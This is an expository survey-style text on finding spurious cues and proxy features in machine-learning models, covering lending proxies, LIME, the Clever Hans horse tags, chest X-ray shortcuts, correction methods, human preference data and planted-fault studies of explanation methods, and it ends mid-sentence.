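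A feature that still predicts the outcome within each group is more likely to be legitimate. But this check assumes that the outcome data are unbiased. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a feature can predict arrests within every group and still carry the bias in the arrest records into the model.

The law treats some proxies more strictly than others. According to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), US lenders routinely use income, credit scores and debt because they help predict repayment, although all three correlate with race. Heavy reliance on postcodes is harder to defend when a less discriminatory model performs about as well. The EU Court of Justice has treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer their tests as a way to find warning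 signs, not as proof that a model is lawful.

Yeom and colleagues let the analyst declare one variable exempt and search for proxies that this variable does not explain. They tested a linear imitation of a Chicago police model that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. When they exempted gang membership, only very weak proxies for race remained. The algorithm cannot determine whether that exemption is justified. Datta and colleagues likewise leave such decisions to human experts, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle" and who rule on each proxy that the search finds.

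At US lenders, several people share that role. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that institutions often sort variables into green (acceptable), yellow (needs analysis) and red (forbidden) lists. Participants said regulators had given no concrete thresholds. The fair lending team advises, but the business side can accept the legal risk and use the model anyway.

Many lenders also withhold demographic data from model developers, who therefore cannot run the two-model procedure themselves. One participant described developers who had to change a model after a bad result without being allowed to see the analysis. Such developers would at least need to know which features and values caused the problem.

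## Spurious cues in images and text

A lender can look up the column that caused a disparity, but the inputs to a chest X-ray model are pixels, which have no fixed meaning. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 of them, and the pixel in one position may show a shoulder in one patient and empty air in the next. Neither an effect curve for that pixel nor its average attribution over many images would mean much. Words can be looked up individually, but a collection of documents contains thousands of them. The analyst therefore has to recognise a fault from a highlighted region, a group of images with similar attributions, or a concept that the model has learned, such as snow.

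### Newsgroup headers and snow

LIME can explain predictions for text and images. For a document, it deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, which gives each word a weight. For an image, it hides patches of neighbouring pixels instead.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorts messages from online newsgroups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Deleting the headers would not have fixed the problem, because the classifier also picked up the names of people who posted often.

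The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject and used them to compare the classifier with a second version trained without many of the misleading words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning improved the original classifier by reading explanations and marking words to delete. Ten people took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately with each person's marked words removed. Two more rounds followed with new participants. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants had never seen those pages.

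The choice of messages to show them mattered. A random selection may repeat the same few words, so the researchers chose a set $V$ that covers as many important words as possible:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\{\text{word } j \text{ explains some message in } V\}\, I_j \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of message $i$, and $I_j$ is the word's overall importance. The program repeatedly adds whichever message raises the coverage $c$ most. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2 and "faith" 1. A message explained by "Posting" and "Host" adds 5 to the coverage. A second message with the same two words adds nothing, so the program next picks one with "faith". This method worked better than random selection, but a rare cue has a low $I_j$, so the reader may never see it.

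The same paper contains a better-known demonstration with photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then classified any animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light background below it. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

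| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had suspected that the classifier relied on snow before they saw the explanations. No group saw a reliable classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have lowered trust in one.

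### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a cue that nobody had planted. They studied PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Their two models, a neural network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors (an older way of summarising an image), both recognised horses well on the test photographs.

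To see which pixels mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the layers:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in one layer, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to it. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from the two units below it, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the output.

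The maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector model often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

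These edits are stronger evidence than the maps. Clark and colleagues found, using images of cats and dogs, that attribution methods can highlight a watermark even in networks that never saw one in training. Lapuschkin and colleagues call models that rely on spurious cues "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

### Clustering the maps

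Someone who looks at only a few relevance maps can easily miss a tag that appears in a fifth of the photographs of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the calculation in detail.

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class, such as "horse".
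2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the calculation and makes it more robust.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is. One option is
$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$
where $h_i$ is map $i$ written as a list of numbers and $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
4. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and calculate $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. Sort the eigenvalues of $L$ from the smallest up. A large gap after the first $k$ suggests $k$ groups.
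5. Use the eigenvectors of those $k$ eigenvalues as coordinates for the maps, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on them.
6. Look at some images from each group and decide whether the highlighted region is a valid reason for the prediction.

Suppose four maps, A to D, have a similarity of 1 between A and B and between C and D, and 0.1 between every other pair. Without each map's similarity to itself, every row of $S$ sums to 1.2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups.

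The method found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse photographs. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. They highlighted the source tag in the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so a program had filled in the borders of the others during image preparation. The borders around aeroplanes were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as a cue. Changing how the program filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

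### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The share of X-rays labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Their outside test used X-rays from Indiana, where the share was 1.0%.

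| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is much higher than the score at either institution because a model can raise it by ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays and 20% of the others, so by the earlier formula for a yes/no feature, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test set. The model did no worse in Indiana than at the two institutions that supplied its training data, so the drop from 0.931 mainly shows that the combined score was inflated. The Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

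A second network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because information about the source was spread through the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. Gichoya and colleagues later found that information about race was also spread through the image.

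Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove such cues. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments' images perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they inspected the images by hand.

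Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients to test whether differences in disease rates cause models to rely on hospital marks. Each set had 10,000 patients from each institution and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the institutions varied. The third column below follows from the yes/no formula.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | Model, both institutions | Model, Indiana |
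|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the model scored better at the institutions it was trained on and worse in Indiana. The Indiana estimates have wide, overlapping error ranges, but they fall steadily as the training set moves away from balance in either direction. Comparing the pooled score with the score at each site is an easy check that needs no outside data.

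The problem was even worse in early detectors of COVID-19, whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt these detectors with the kind of data their developers had used. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

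Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and calculated

$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is how many of them had a larger effect than the marker. In their example, the swap lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image, and no random patch did as much ($p$ = 0.001). For the negative image it raised the log-odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Four random patches had an even larger effect ($p$ = 0.005), so the network was also sensitive to some edits that had nothing to do with markers. The control is useful for exactly this reason, since a large change after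 an edit could otherwise pass for proof of a specific cue.

A later COVID-19 study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found that saliency maps highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lungs. A swap test could check whether the model's predictions depend on those objects, which highlighting alone doesn't show.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a cue that works there too. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they have never seen. If either is linked to the disease in both places, the score at the outside hospital will look sound even if the network relies on that cue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, although they did not measure how much of the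 remaining half such cues explain. One remedy is to train the network to ignore a known cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the beam, and the pneumonia classifier became more accurate at outside hospitals.

### Correcting a model with few labelled examples

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct an image classifier that relies on a known cue. They used five datasets:

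- synthetic squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background
- smiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling people
- blond hair, with the person's sex as the cue
- breast cancer in tissue slides, where the two source hospitals' images had different tints
- ovarian follicles, whose size is linked to their stage of growth but does not define it

The first four came in two versions with different patterns of correlation, so there were nine tests in total. Each version had only 800 training and 200 validation images. The rarest combinations, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, had eight training images and two validation images.

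Ordinary validation accuracy was badly misleading. On one version of the tissue slides it was 99.0%, but on test images, accuracy averaged 55.3% across the four combinations of class and cue and was only 9.2% for the worst combination. The table uses this average group accuracy, and its third column is the mean of the nine results that Delzer and Bender report.

| Method | How it corrects the model | Nine tests, mean | Follicles |
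|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups it gets wrong | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from the network's internal values | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue during retraining | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that a teacher has checked | 84.1% | 83.9% |

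P-ClArC represents the cue as a direction in the network. Let $a$ be the list of internal values for an image, $v$ a direction of length 1 that separates images with the cue from images without it, and $z$ the average of $a$ over images without it. The corrected values are

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

If $v$ points along the first of two values, an image with $a = (9, 4)$ and a reference of $z = (2, 3)$ becomes $(2, 4)$. The correction gives the cue the same value in every image and leaves the other value unchanged. Real networks rarely separate the cue from useful information this cleanly, so the correction usually removes some useful information too.

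Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds altered images to the training data. A program edits each image slightly until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher checks the result. In a smile classifier, for example, if only a watermark has changed and the person still isn't smiling, the new image is added with its original label. This gives the classifier more examples of rare combinations of watermark and expression.

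CFKD needs no labels for the cue, but it does need a teacher to judge the altered images. A human expert in that role would have to judge up to 4,000 images, four for each of 1,000 originals. In the experiments the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data that the competing methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent team should test whether it still ranks first. CFKD made no difference on one version of the tissue slides, and the researchers could not find out why.

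The results for DFR give some indication of how many labelled examples are needed, though the study does not establish a minimum. With eight images per group, DFR raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over eight tests. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, it raised accuracy by 10.2 points, but these data also had a weaker natural correlation. In most of the other tests, the network had already memorised the retraining images, which left DFR little to correct, so fresh images would probably have helped.

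Developers need labelled examples for validation as well. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a search over many settings will find some that get both right by luck. For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the settings that looked best on validation images sometimes performed poorly on the test images.

Delzer and Bender also tried to get the group labels from SpRAy instead of using the true ones. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine tests, mostly by drawing the groups by hand on a plot, because automatic clustering almost never worked. Even the watermark was difficult. Only six of the 30 images in one small group that SpRAy picked out belonged there. Every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied, whereas the tag in the original horse photographs was either present or absent. The researchers also knew which cue they were looking for, which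 an analyst with a new dataset would not.

Some of these failures would count as successes in a search for unknown faults. On the tissue slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only in the healthy class. For blond hair, it grouped faces by background colour. Neither was the intended cue, but a developer would want to know about both before using the data.

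### Models trained without labels

A model can pick up irrelevant patterns even when its training data have no labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanation methods based on LRP to show that this is widespread. Developers build many other systems on such models, and those systems can inherit the fault. For example, a small classifier trained on top of one may rely on image borders even if its own training labels are clean.

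Anomaly detectors, which flag images that differ from normal ones, can also rely on spurious cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the pixels highlighted by explanations with marks showing where the real defects were. Every detector in the study sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason, and the reasons differed between detectors. Averaging several detectors reduced the problem and improved the results, presumably because of these differences.

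Attribution maps show where a model responds but not what it responds to, and cues such as a tint have no location. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore describes the model's neurons. A second model, trained to represent the meaning of images and text, assigns each neuron a list of numbers. These lists form a searchable database of what the neurons represent, linked to the training data and the predictions. An analyst could search it for "watermark" or "ruler" without looking through thousands of maps.

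Such a search depends on the analyst thinking of the right word, so it suits suspected cues better than unknown ones. The second model must also work well on the subject matter, which is hard to achieve for tissue slides. Finding a neuron that represents a watermark doesn't prove that the prediction depends on the watermark, and the direct way to test that is still to edit the image.

### Preference data for language models

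Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to choose responses because of a superficial feature, the language model will learn to produce that feature.

Earlier studies looked for particular tendencies, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for them without a list of suspects, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the numerical representation of a text, $x$, as a long list of features $u$, most of them zero for any one text. In its basic form, it minimises

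$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k u_k \qquad u = \max(0,\, Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = Vu + c$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the text's representation rebuilt from the features, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on active features, and $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are what the network learns. Because few features are active at once, each tends to stand for something that a person can name after reading the texts that activate it most.

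The analyst can then relate the features to people's choices. A simple way is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(u_k^A - u_k^B)$$

Suppose the feature "uses headers" is 1 when a response has headers and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient $\beta_k$ is 0.7. If only response A has headers and the two responses are otherwise alike, the odds that people prefer A are about 2 to 1.

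Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If both responses in nearly every pair have headers, the data cannot show whether people prefer headers. A developer who wants the model to learn when to refuse a request should first check that enough pairs contain one refusal and one answer. Held-out accuracy would not reveal a shortage of these pairs.

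*What's In My Human Feedback?* finds that, across seven datasets, a few readable features account for most of the signal black-box models use to predict people's choices. A related abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets. One example of such a concept is a response in several paragraphs with headers.

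A concept of this kind is not always a fault. People may prefer headers because they make a long explanation easier to read, although that preference can still be unsuitable for a model that answers short questions. The coefficient can also mislead if headers are a proxy for length. Responses with headers are usually longer, and people may be choosing them for their length. Comparing pairs of similar length, or rewriting responses without their headers and asking people again, would separate a preference for headers from a preference for length.

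Developers can use the same tool to examine the reward model instead of the data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models rely too heavily on unstable features, which makes their preferences inconsistent. These inconsistencies form a recognisable pattern in a sparse autoencoder trained on the reward model's internal values, so a developer can detect them and adjust the features involved without retraining. The paper proposes monitoring those features while a language model trains on the reward, but only as future work. Its conclusion leaves open whether repairing the reward model would lead to a better language model.

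If the fault is in the preference data, a developer can relabel or remove the affected pairs and retrain. The newsgroup classifier's held-out accuracy fell after the repair, and the improvement showed only on the new web pages. The retrained reward model may likewise agree less often with the original comparisons, so the developer needs to test it on new comparisons in which the unwanted feature does not predict the choice.

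## Tests with deliberately planted faults

Many of the faults described so far were found because someone noticed something odd, and nobody knows how many others the same people missed. Researchers can plant faults themselves and measure how often people miss them. They then know where each fault is and how large it is, and they can train the same model without it for comparison.

A test with planted faults needs to report both how often analysts flag a faulty model and how often they flag a clean one, because an analyst who calls every model suspicious will find every planted fault. The result also depends on the choice of fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world settings, and proposes a shared collection of decoy datasets and faulty models.

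### Six issues in census data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems they met in their daily work. They then built six such problems into a test based on the *Adult* census income data. Eleven people who worked with machine learning each received the data, a trained model and its explanations in an interactive notebook. Six had an EBM with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were about equally accurate on test rows (0.907 and 0.904).

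| Issue | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in values | Age set to 38, the mean, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate values | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education stored both in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
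| Change over time | A question about whether a model of 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The age fault resembles the filled-in P/F ratios in intensive care, except that it affected only high earners. It therefore raised the share of high earners at age 38 and produced an upward spike in the curve.

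The paper reports that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six issues, although the counts in the table come to 2.6. Even this overstates how well they read the plots, because people can doubt a model of 1994 data without looking at any explanation, and the last item tested whether they realised that 20 cases were too few. For the four faults in the columns, the group made 11 of 44 possible detections, an average of one per person. The researchers had also pointed participants to the right column, for example by asking how age relates to income, and they counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. An analyst who has to decide which of a dozen curves to inspect would probably do worse.

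Participants were still confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One person saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked the mean ages in the raw data, found that they matched the SHAP plot, and concluded that the data were fine. But the means and the plot both came from the same altered column, so their agreement was not evidence that the column was correct.

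The study had no group that worked without explanations and no clean dataset, so it cannot show whether the tools helped or how often the same people would have suspected faults in clean data.

### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each respondent saw either the EBM's plots or the SHAP plots, drawn from the same faulty data and models as before, but could not explore the data. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top of the ranking and the most important at the bottom.

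The scrambled plots lowered respondents' confidence in the model, and those who saw an EBM became more sceptical than those who saw SHAP. But scrambling made no significant difference to their confidence in the explanations, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. All respondents, including those shown correct plots, were rating a model that contained every planted fault. Across all groups, 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment and 14.2% a neutral one, so about two-thirds favoured using it.

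Some respondents invented reasons for what they saw. One argued that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. Few could explain what the plots meant. Only 1.9% accurately described the score axis of an effect curve, and 47.6% did not understand it at all. Respondents who used the EBM answered factual questions about the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding.

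People with more experience, and people who read the plots more accurately, gave lower ratings for deployment. The effect of experience was modest. Its correlation with confidence in the explanations was only -0.17, though Kaur and colleagues call the link strong. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled plots.

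### The age fault with comparison groups

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* added the missing comparisons. The researchers drew many samples from the census data, planted the age fault in each with 50% probability, and trained a model on each. Guessing would therefore be right about half the time. They recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and split them into four groups of 20. Three groups saw explanations from different methods, and the fourth saw only the models' predictions. Each participant judged 15 models for practice, with feedback after every five, and then 15 more without feedback.

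The researchers also trained a neural network to answer the same question from the same material. Its accuracy indicates whether the material contains enough information, regardless of whether people can use it.

| Material | People, 1,000 rows | Program, 1 row | Program, 10 rows | Program, 100 rows | Program, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| EBM | 64.4% | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |
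| LIME | 48.0% | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

The SHAP and EBM plots contained everything needed for a perfect score, but people used only part of it. Suppose each answer was either knowledge or a coin toss, and let $k$ be the share of models that people really recognised as faulty or clean. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad k = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

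which gives 35% for SHAP and 29% for the EBM. These figures are close to the 4 in 11 who noticed the age fault in the earlier study, although the online workers were not data scientists and had practised on this very fault. Scores varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points in the SHAP group. Some had probably learned to recognise the spike while others were still guessing.

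The group with only predictions did worse than guessing, for no obvious reason, and the 95% interval for its accuracy lies entirely below 50%. The SHAP group's gain of 17 percentage points over a coin toss is therefore a safer measure than its gain of 27 over this group.

The program had advantages an analyst would not have. It could learn from up to 1,000 labelled examples, while people had 15. The fault was also stronger than in the original study, affecting 30% instead of 10%, because this made the plots look more like the original ones. At 10%, the program's accuracy averaged 82% with SHAP and 75% with the EBM. However, accuracy varied so much between runs that training may have failed in some of them.

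The researchers tested only the program on redundant features. With SHAP, it was 75% accurate when the duplication covered 10% of the rows and almost perfect at 90%. With the EBM, it was unreliable at every level, and with LIME it was close to guessing.

LIME did better in another experiment, where participants had to say whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. Those with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, against 41.4% with SHAP and 45.7% with an additive model. A method that helps people predict the effect of a small change may be useless for finding a faulty column, and vice versa.

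### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted two data faults in photographs of birds and dogs. For the first, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, which made the background a spurious cue. A network trained on these images assigned 97% of empty backgrounds to the matching animal, which confirmed that it had learned the cue. For the second fault, they swapped the labels of 10% of the training images.

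The researchers compared attribution maps using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For the background fault, the maps of 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map of the background. The researchers had built this reference partly from each method's own map of an empty background, which made high scores more likely. Against a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Most of the maps did highlight the background, but less clearly than the first set of scores suggests.

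The explanation maps showed no usable sign of the label errors. One network was trained with the right label for an image and another with the wrong one, and the similarity between their maps of that image was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense, because the animal's outline can matter as much to the answer "dog" as to "bird".

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

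| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated Gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, although its maps contained almost no sign of the fault. They relied overwhelmingly on its predictions, which they could check against the photographs. For the background model, most said that the maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. Such a model can predict correctly as long as the backgrounds stay the same, so the maps may be the only sign of the fault. Everyone in the study saw maps, so the study does not show how much the maps helped.

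### Tags, stripes and blur

The background test gave the maps an advantage because the researchers knew which cue to look for and chose images that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens without that knowledge. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and linked one class in each set to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

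Before testing any explanation, they checked that each model relied on the planted cue:

$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\left[\hat f(x^{+}) = j \;\middle|\; \hat f(x) \ne j\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class linked to the cue. A score of 0.9 means that adding the cue makes the model assign 90% of the other images to class $j$. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models scoring below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as sound.

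They then used the similarity index to calculate three measures for attribution maps:

- **Detection** compares the faulty model's map of an image containing the cue with a map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and sound models' maps of images without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who has only ordinary images gets no warning.
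- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound model then looks faulty too.

The table shows the results for hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes back only positive signals.

| Method | Tag: detection | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: detection | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
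|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag for the faulty model, and none clearly highlighted the blur. But the maps for the fault-free model also resembled the tag-only map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks.

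Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps give no warning when the user has only images without the cue. The figures support this less clearly. Their guide counts a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak, so the faulty and sound models' maps of these images differed for three of the four methods. But a user with only one model cannot make that comparison, and two sound models trained from different starting points might differ just as much.

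The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it detected blur poorly. Scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not reveal that the model relied on a tag. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affects the model's error on a chosen test image. They can rank training images with tags highly, but only if the user happens to choose a test image with a tag.

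One method that searches for concepts automatically only partly solves this problem. It cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a concept. It isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the scale used in the 2020 study. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

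| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only concept activation led informed participants to reject the faulty model, and no method led uninformed participants to do so. Each of the three methods did lower the uninformed group's median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a drop reported as statistically significant. With influence functions, the drop may have reflected general caution, since the sound model also received a 3. A neutral rating of 3 would not stop a faulty model from being deployed, but it might prompt someone to ask for another test.

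### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their images showed simple shapes, and the cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they followed these steps:

1. Train 100 networks on images where the cue marks one class, and 100 on clean images.
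2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and label each explanation with the kind of network that produced it.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the explanation.
4. Test the classifier on new images explained by the other 60 networks. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of explanation are equally common, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach is

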